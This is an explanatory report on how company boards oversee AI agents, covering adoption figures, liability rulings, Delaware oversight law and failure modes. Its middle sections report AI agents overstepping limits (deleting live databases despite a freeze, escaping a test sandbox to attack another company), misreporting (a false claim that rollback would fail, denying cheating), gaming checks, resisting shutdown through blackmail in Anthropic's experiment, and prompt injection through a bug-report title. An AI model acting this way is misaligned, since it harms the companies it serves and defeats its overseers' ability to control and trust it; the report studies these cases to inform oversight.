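# What company boards owe in overseeing the risks of AI agents

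## What does a board oversee when its company uses AI agents?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to direct its business. Employees, contractors and machines that follow fixed instructions do most of the work a board oversees. In the last few years, many companies have also started using AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through tools, accounts or other systems. Few of these companies develop AI models. Most buy an agent, or build one on another firm's model, and use it to write code, answer customers, change records or pay bills.

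Directors' duties in overseeing AI agents depend on law much older than the agents themselves. That law requires less than many directors suppose, and it makes them pay out of their own pockets even less often. It therefore helps to distinguish what a statute or a court requires, what can cost a director money, and what a careful board would do anyway.

### What an agent does

A chatbot answers questions with text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Fixed automation, such as a script that pays every invoice matching a purchase order, takes actions itself but only follows steps that a programmer set in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the steps as it works. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors, describes a system that receives a high-level objective, reasons through the task, uses tools such as databases or search, and adjusts to feedback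 until it meets the objective.

A manufacturer might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives by email for 46 pumps at $400 each, a total of $18,400. The agent reads the attachment, extracts the order number and looks up the purchase order, which covers only 40 pumps. A fixed script would stop there and send the invoice to a clerk, but the agent writes to the supplier to ask about the difference. The supplier replies that a plant manager ordered six more by telephone, and attaches a delivery note. The agent compares the note with the warehouse's record of goods received, which shows 46 pumps, and adds the explanation to the file. The company requires a person's approval only for payments above $25,000, so the agent releases the payment.

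That is one run, meaning a complete attempt at a task, with the log of its steps. Nobody at the manufacturer had written a rule about telephone orders. The model treated the supplier's reply and the warehouse record as enough, but an experienced clerk might have asked whether the plant manager had authority to order anything.

The agent could send the payment because of its permissions, which are the systems and data it can use, the money it can spend and the actions it can take without asking anyone. Its permissions cover a mailbox, the purchasing and warehouse records, and payments of up to $25,000. With read-only permission, the same model could only have drafted a recommendation. If it could also edit suppliers' bank details, someone might be able to redirect the company's money with a forged email.

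### How many companies use them

Official surveys measure the use of AI in general much better than the use of agents. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) is an exception. It found that 16% of businesses used some form of AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about one business in a hundred. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses used AI in the year to spring 2026, three times the share two years earlier. Of those users, 28.2% had "virtual agents or chat bots", a category that combines two quite different things.

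Survey averages that count every business equally understate the AI use that the board of a large company is likely to face. In the United States, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of businesses between December 2025 and early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper that draws on the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function. The figure rose to 32% when firms were weighted by employment, and was 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of UK firms with ten or more employees were using AI in June 2026, but it cites a survey of senior executives that put the figure for UK firms at 71%.

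Use also remains fairly shallow. Only 10% of the AI-using firms in the ONS survey called their use extensive. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering. It places the companies' production use in the lower half of a six-level maturity scale, though four were experimenting with more ambitious uses. The supply of agents is growing faster. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 deployed agents, of which 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025 and 13 are platforms for automating work inside businesses.

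### Who answers for what an agent does

So far, courts have held the company responsible, although the decisions are few and most concern chatbots. In the best-known case, a small claim, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot replied that a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which excluded claims made after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot.

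In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but lawyers often cite this one because the airline's argument is likely to be the first that a company in the same position thinks of.

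In May 2026, a more senior court considered a fuller version of the argument. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, in a judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, ruled against a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had falsely told users that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic surgery. The company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could establish why it had given those answers, and that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on accurate material. The court rejected this defence, reasoning that the company set the limits within which the chatbot worked and had proved its control after the complaint, when a new instruction and a keyword filter stopped the false answers.

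The German court's order is against the company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the court as holding the doctors liable. The order threatens the managing directors with detention if the company breaches it, and the court allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper also sees a trend towards effectively strict liability (liability without fault) for chatbots' statements. The Canadian decision did not go that far, because it rested on a lack of care. In California, AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

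The closest ruling on an actual AI agent is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, and the appeals court lifted it. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's central finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) stresses that the ruling depended heavily on the product's design, since the user's own browser, and never Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. The court left tort claims open and said there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility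 for agents. It let the ruling stand in September, as *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reported.

The decision favoured Perplexity, which is a vendor, an outside firm that supplies the agent. Its reasoning is less favourable to a deploying company, one that uses agents in its own business. If the agent is a tool, its actions are those of whoever is using it. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments attached to McCarthy's post, asks how the ruling affects users, whom a website can still hold to its terms of service.

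Contracts raise the same issue. Suppose the accounts-payable agent promises a supplier payment within ten days. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company is bound by its representative's promise if the company's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the representative had authority to make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that this doctrine already covers AI in customer service, without treating the software as a legal person. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues more broadly that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A vendor may also be liable. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points to *Mobley v. Workday*, where a court let discrimination claims proceed against the supplier of a tool for screening job applicants. Adding the vendor as a defendant would not release the company that deployed the agent.

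### Who decides inside the company

Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger, but they do not run the company. The directors appoint the chief executive, approve the strategy and the largest transactions, and delegate daily business to management. Delaware's corporation statute allows this delegation by providing that the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts they have chosen with reasonable care.

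Boards leave much of the detailed work to committees. PwC recommends that the audit committee oversee AI risk and the use of AI in financial reporting, the compensation committee the effects on the workforce, and the nominating committee the directors' own knowledge of AI. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee. If any directors reviewed the accounts-payable agent, it would be those on the audit committee.

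The decision to deploy a single AI agent probably would not reach the board. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article on common-law countries, places the question of whether to deploy AI within the board's responsibility for strategy. That is right for a plan to rebuild customer service around agents, but a single agent seldom looks like strategy. Companies usually decide which purchases need senior approval by price, and a subscription to an agent may cost very little compared with the payments that pass through it. Some agents arrive as a new feature in software the company already has, and employees start using others themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it, and in the ONS survey larger businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used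 AI.

A board can oversee who may grant permissions to AI agents and up to what limit, who checks the agents' runs, and what gets reported upward. It rarely oversees agents one by one, and it could not usefully read the logs of their runs. Which decisions the board should keep for itself is a harder question, and the answer depends on the business.

### What directors owe, and to whom

American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its shareholders. The directors of a manufacturer incorporated in Delaware therefore owe duties under Delaware law, even if all its factories are in Ohio. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are Delaware corporations, although some well-known companies, including Tesla, have reincorporated elsewhere. Specialist judges in Delaware's Court of Chancery hear these cases without a jury, and even lawyers elsewhere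 usually look to the court because of its long record of written opinions.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two fiduciary duties, which are duties owed by people who manage what belongs to others. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. A director who votes for a contract for AI agents without opening the papers may breach this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and put the company's interests before their own. A director breaches it if she awards the contract to a vendor she secretly owns.

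Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that disinterested directors informed themselves and acted in good faith. Unless a claimant rebuts that presumption, courts will not judge whether the decision was a good one. If a board studied the accounts-payable agent, approved it and then saw it lose money, the loss alone would not make the directors liable.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* is the standard example of directors who lost that protection. In September 1980 the chief executive of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, asked his board to approve its sale at $55 a share. The directors heard a 20-minute oral presentation and approved the sale in about two hours, without a study of the company's value and without having read the merger agreement. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent in informing themselves, even though the price was well above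 the market price and nobody proved that they were dishonest or had anything to gain. The defendants settled for $23.5 million.

A board would be acting much as Trans Union's did if it approved agents across the finance department after a short talk and a demonstration, with nothing in writing about what the agents may do or how often they err. Its directors would breach their duty of care, but would probably owe no damages, because most large companies now have an exculpation clause in their charters. Delaware's legislature allowed these clauses in 1986, in response to the Trans Union case. They free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for breaches of the duty of loyalty or acts in bad faith. Since 2022 a charter can exculpate senior officers too, but not against claims that belong to the company, so a finance chief who was grossly negligent in approving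 the agents could still have to pay the company damages.

Most losses from an AI agent would injure the company itself, so the legal claim would belong to the company. If an agent pays $3 million to a fraudster, for example, the board normally decides whether to sue, even though its members may be the ones at fault. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that too few of its members could consider the request impartially. The claimants in *Van Gorkom* did not have to do this because they sued over the price of their own shares.

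Because directors don't owe damages for carelessness, a shareholder seeking them has to show disloyalty or bad faith. If people below the board brought in the agents, there may be no board decision for the business judgment rule to protect or for a shareholder to challenge. The shareholder can still claim that the directors failed to monitor the company, which Delaware treats as a matter of loyalty under the duty of oversight. *AI in the Boardroom*, a law firm's note to directors by Bafus, Bell and Grasso, already extends that duty to AI, particularly where the technology is critical to the business.

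## How do AI agents fail once companies deploy them?

Most failures of deployed AI agents have one of four causes. An agent can make an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a document. A company can give it more permissions than it needs, so that a small mistake affects systems unrelated to the task. An outsider can manipulate it by hiding instructions in something it reads (prompt injection). Or its behaviour can be misaligned, meaning that it competently pursues something other than what the company wants.

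The manufacturer's accounts-payable agent could wrongly pay out $18,400 for several reasons. It might confuse two suppliers with similar names. It might find that it can edit suppliers' bank details, and change an account number to get a rejected payment through. It might act on a notice that a supplier has changed banks, hidden in an emailed invoice as white text on a white background. Or, if the finance department judges it by how many invoices it clears each day, it might clear a disputed one by recording a delivery that never arrived. The ledger entry would look much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A second check of suppliers' names wouldn't stop the agent from acting on hidden text, and an agent that ignores hidden text may still be able to edit bank details.

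Incidents often have several causes, and the agent's own explanation does little to separate them. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a file, the model generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which may not describe the process that led to the deletion. Journalists widely quoted the apologetic explanations that two of the agents below produced, but the logs and the companies' accounts are better evidence.

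### Honest error

An AI model chooses its next step based on its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of earlier steps. When these are ambiguous or incomplete, the model tends to assume the most likely reading and carry on. If that reading is wrong, a chatbot gives a wrong answer, as Air Canada's did, but an agent acts on the error and then treats the result as fact when it chooses the following step. An agent that misreads one order number can email the wrong supplier, put a false note in the file and make a mistaken payment.

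A conventional script usually stops at an invoice it cannot handle, but an AI agent may process the invoice incorrectly and continue. The agent's mistake usually passes validation rules because the supplier exists, the amount is a number and the total is below the approval limit. A company also learns less from testing an agent before release than from testing a script, since a model can handle an invoice correctly in one run and get the same invoice wrong in the next.

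In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent still had access to the live database, and it deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation. It also said, falsely, that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the lasting damage was small, but a more trusting user might have assumed the records were gone.

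The statement about the rollback may have been a mistake, though Lemkin also thought the agent might have made it up. The deletion is harder to classify. The agent had been explicitly told to change nothing, so this was more than a slip, but nobody has shown that it was pursuing a different goal. The freeze depended on the model following that instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes to the software. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without touching the code.

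### Excessive permissions

Most companies give employees and programs more access than they need. This often does little harm, because a clerk who can open the payroll folder has no reason to do so, and a script uses only the commands its programmer wrote. But an agent that meets an obstacle looks for another way to finish the task, and it may try any password, file or command within reach. Access controls check whether a credential is valid and permits the action, so they can allow an action that nobody asked for.

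On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses, lost the live database its customers relied on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it used an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, which it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not realise that it also allowed live data to be deleted. With a single command, the agent deleted the database within nine seconds, apparently along with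 its backups.

Crane noticed and alerted Railway within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of the bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane's post-mortem dates from that weekend, when the data still seemed lost, but *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes of contact between its chief executive and Crane, after about 30 hours of disruption.

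In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of why nothing stopped the command. Users who deleted something on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it before it took effect, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. The agent had a valid token, and the interface treated its request like one from any automated script. Crane complains that all of Railway's tokens carried unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

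The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy, which was probably an honest error. The same error would have done no damage if the agent's token could only manage domains. PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but they didn't stop it, just as the freeze hadn't stopped the agent at Replit. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane writes, referring to the standing instructions that a company or vendor gives a model.

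Similar reports keep appearing. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the two incidents with detailed accounts fit its description.

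### Manipulation from outside

An AI model receives the company's instructions, customers' emails and the contents of web pages as one stream of text, whereas a well-built conventional program keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes. The model learns only through training, and imperfectly, which text to follow. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent, perhaps in an invoice, a calendar invitation or a code comment, can therefore try to give it instructions.

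Many security tools look for malicious code, stolen passwords or logins from strange places, and prompt injection requires none of these. The attacker writes an instruction in ordinary language, and an agent that follows it uses its own valid credentials on its usual machine. The accounts-payable agent has to read emails from strangers to do its job, so the company cannot simply block them.

Cline, which makes a coding assistant, suffered an attack of this kind in February 2026. Since December, it had been using an AI agent to sort the bug reports that the public files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker wrote an instruction into the title of a report, and the agent carried it out. The agent had no permission to publish software, but as Willison (2026) explains, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that published Cline's nightly releases.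 An attacker could steal the credential that process used by planting files in the cache.

On 17 February somebody used a compromised credential to publish an altered version of Cline. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer, on the machine of anyone who installed or updated Cline. In its post-mortem, Cline stressed that OpenClaw is a legitimate product and that the rest of the package had not changed. Users therefore had little outward sign of trouble. Cline published a corrected version after about eight hours. By then developers had downloaded the altered one about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). An attacker with worse intentions could have done far more damage.

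A security researcher, Adnan Khan, had already found the weakness and reported it privately to Cline, and Willison faults the company for not dealing with the report promptly. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's code.

Some models resist prompt injection much better than others, but none is immune. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked agents through material the agents read. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and that every model failed at least once. The competition's paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), counts 8,648 successful attacks across 41 scenarios, or about 3% of attempts. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply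 to the user showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk because attackers can try again. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, about 140 of them give an even chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, it takes eight attempts. Real attackers may be less skilled than the competitors and may not see how the agent responds, but sending another email costs them almost nothing.

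### Misaligned behaviour

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated checker scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. This includes shortcuts that score well without completing the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking. A model that has learned to take such shortcuts may alter the test that reveals a fault in a program, even if it could repair the fault.

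Companies that deploy agents also rely on automated checks to accept work, such as whether software passes its tests, accounts reconcile and the queue of complaints shrinks. An agent that cheats can satisfy all of these checks, so the usual reports to management record a success. Such misaligned behaviour is harder to catch this way than honest errors, which occur more or less at random, so some of them fail a check.

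Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

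Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A company that lets its vendor choose the model may not know where in this range its model falls. The ranking also changes with the type of failure, since Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal notes that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

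Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Logs are more reliable, at least for now. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review, but in none did it effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all, though this depends on someone doing the monitoring.

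Cheating in a test can also harm people outside it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke out of the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. These agents belonged to a developer and were attempting an offensive cybersecurity task, so the case is weak evidence of how an agent that pays invoices would behave. But it shows that misaligned agents can harm a company that never deployed them.

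The best-known experiment on misaligned behaviour in an office is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025 and which tested 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, the model managed email at a fictional company and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. An instruction not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

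The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The study is therefore weak evidence that an office agent will blackmail anyone, but better evidence that a model can deliberately choose a harmful act when its goal conflicts with what the company wants, even if it has only authorised access and no outsider is involved.

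Developers have since made progress on this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) reports training experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training material looked quite unlike the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results in separate audits. A vendor's good result on a well-known test may therefore reflect either a real change in the model or familiarity with the questions, which is one reason to ask how the vendor obtained it.

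### From a test score to a workplace

A company that runs an agent thousands of times will see even rare failures. Suppose an agent fails in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that 100 runs all succeed is 0.992^100, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 55%. In general, if the failure rate per run is p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to three of Gray Swan's cheating rates.

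| Cheating rate per run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8% | 33% | 55% |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 34% | 88% | 98% |
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 57% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The lower figure implies a 21% chance of at least one failure in 20 runs, and the upper figure implies an 80% chance.

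The assumption that runs fail independently is also doubtful. If an agent goes wrong whenever a supplier uses a certain invoice layout, its failures will come in batches, and the company may see none for weeks and then forty in a day. In the extreme case, where 100 runs all succeed or all fail together, the chance of any failure stays at 0.8%, but a failure affects all 100. The average number of failures is the same as if the runs were independent, but a finance department that has planned for an occasional mistaken payment could find the batch much harder to handle.

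Agents can also become more likely to cheat when they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents submitted solutions to a shared record, and Vaid varied what they found there. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the example, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

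In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company whose agents share a code repository or notes has a similar setup, although the experiments used tasks that invited cheating. Deleting an example of cheating from the shared record may matter as much as rejecting it.

A company can't tell from these figures how often its own agents will fail. Testers choose scenarios in which a shortcut is available, because they can't study cheating without one, but much office work has no such shortcut. Suppose that one run in 50 at the manufacturer presents a shortcut, and that the agent takes it as often as in the tests. The agent would then cheat in one of every 6,250 runs if its model cheats 0.8% of the time in tests, and in about one of every 80 if its model cheats 62.8% of the time. The one in 50 is invented, and no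 published test can supply the true figure, because it depends on the company's tasks and on the checks the agent has to pass.

The workplace rate could also be higher than the test score. A company's own instructions, tools and deadlines may push the agent towards shortcuts that the testers never tried. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. This is a reason not to treat a test score as an upper limit, although the comparison does not prove that the model's belief caused the difference.

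Testers also miss some failures. NIST, the US standards institute, searched the records of past agent tests for cheating and had people confirm each successful case of cheating it reported. It still warned that its figures include only what its tool detected and should not be read as absolute claims about any model's behaviour.

Collections of incidents record failures in real use but not how many runs went well, so they can't show how often agents fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier labeled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, with some reports in more than one category. It rated nearly four-fifths as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a test that an agent quietly rewrote,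 so the small share for reward hacking may partly reflect how seldom anyone notices it. To estimate its own failure rate, a company has to examine a sample of its agents' runs, including those that appeared to succeed.

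## What does the duty of oversight require?

Directors rarely see an AI agent's failures themselves and learn of them, if at all, from management's reports, as they do with contaminated food or badly built aircraft. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such risks to the board, and must respond to what the system shows. If they do this, they can owe nothing even when their efforts fail and the company pays heavily for a disaster.

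### From suspicion to reporting systems

For more than thirty years, Delaware law let directors wait for signs of trouble before acting. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees of an electrical equipment manufacturer had fixed prices with its competitors. In the passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Shareholder litigation*, the shareholders argued that the directors were liable because they had done nothing to detect or prevent such violations. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, holding that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion.

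The Court of Chancery took a different view in *In re Caremark* (1996). Prosecutors believed that Caremark, a health-care company, had illegally paid doctors for referring patients. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors, then agreed to a settlement that gave the company promises of better compliance but no money. To decide whether the settlement was fair, Chancellor William Allen had to estimate what the claim was worth.

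Allen thought it was worth very little and approved the settlement. But he also wrote that directors' duty to stay informed requires a good-faith attempt to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for getting information to them. They would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight." He called this possibly the hardest theory in corporation law for a plaintiff to win on.

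The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. The court held that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or control, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. In either case, they must have known they were not doing their job. An outside report showed that AmSouth had a long-standing compliance programme and that the board received regular reports on it. The court therefore upheld the dismissal of the claim, even though the programme had failed.

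### Why liability requires bad faith

*Stone* also settled that the duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. The court reasoned that loyalty includes acting in good faith, and that a director who knowingly neglects the job is not acting in good faith. A director who knowingly fails to ask about money laundering can therefore breach the duty of loyalty without gaining anything by it.

The requirement of bad faith also protects directors when they fail to act. The business judgment rule protects decisions but, as Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill* explains, does not apply to omissions. Without some other limit, a court could ask after every disaster whether a reasonable board would have looked harder. Delaware courts instead ask whether the directors consciously disregarded their duty.

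*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) collects earlier judges' definitions of bad faith, including "intentional dereliction of duty". Gross negligence is not enough, although Delaware corporate cases define it as something close to recklessness. A director who skims a safety report and misunderstands it has been careless. If she sees that the report describes continuing violations and decides not to fix them because of the expense, she has probably acted in bad faith.

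An oversight claim is difficult to prove, but a shareholder who proves one has also proved bad faith, which exculpation clauses do not cover. Delaware's statute also prevents the company from reimbursing the director for damages, though insurance may still pay.

### What counts as a system

Blue Bell Creameries makes only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspections and outside audits.

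Strine (2019) reversed that decision for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The manuals and inspections showed that people in the plants dealt with food safety, but not that the board did. The board had no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Tests found listeria in the plants in 2013 and 2014, but the court said this information "never made its way to the board" (quoted in Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*, 2019).

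The directors replied that managers regularly briefed them on operations. But managers decided whether those briefings covered food safety. According to JD Supra, the court thought *Caremark* "would be a chimera" if this arrangement were enough where compliance was "essential and mission critical".

A mission-critical risk is so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to have a way to monitor it. Food safety clearly qualified for a company that sold only food. A company with many products has no risk that so obviously qualifies, and courts have not listed which risks do. JD Supra's account suggests that courts will expect the most oversight where a product could endanger public health or safety. Boards still have wide discretion over how they monitor these risks, so *Marchand* does not require a particular committee or a minimum number of meetings.

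In September 2021, the court reached a similar result for Boeing, a much larger company. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and that managers brought it up when they chose to. The judge, Morgan Zurn, let the shareholders pursue the claim that the board had no real system for overseeing safety. The judge also let them pursue a claim that the directors had ignored a red flag by treating the first crash mainly as a publicity and litigation problem and failing to investigate whether the aircraft was safe.

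The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. These changes largely determined the outcome of the next case.

### When a warning becomes a red flag

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the panel to replace defective rivets from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems. They did not put the bolts back, record the removal or have anyone inspect the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, capped production of the 737 MAX and alleged 97 violations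 of its rules.

Shareholders sued again. By then, the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It would have been hard to argue that Boeing had no oversight system, so the shareholders argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. They supported this with 95 pages of allegations drawn from reports to the board and its committees. Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

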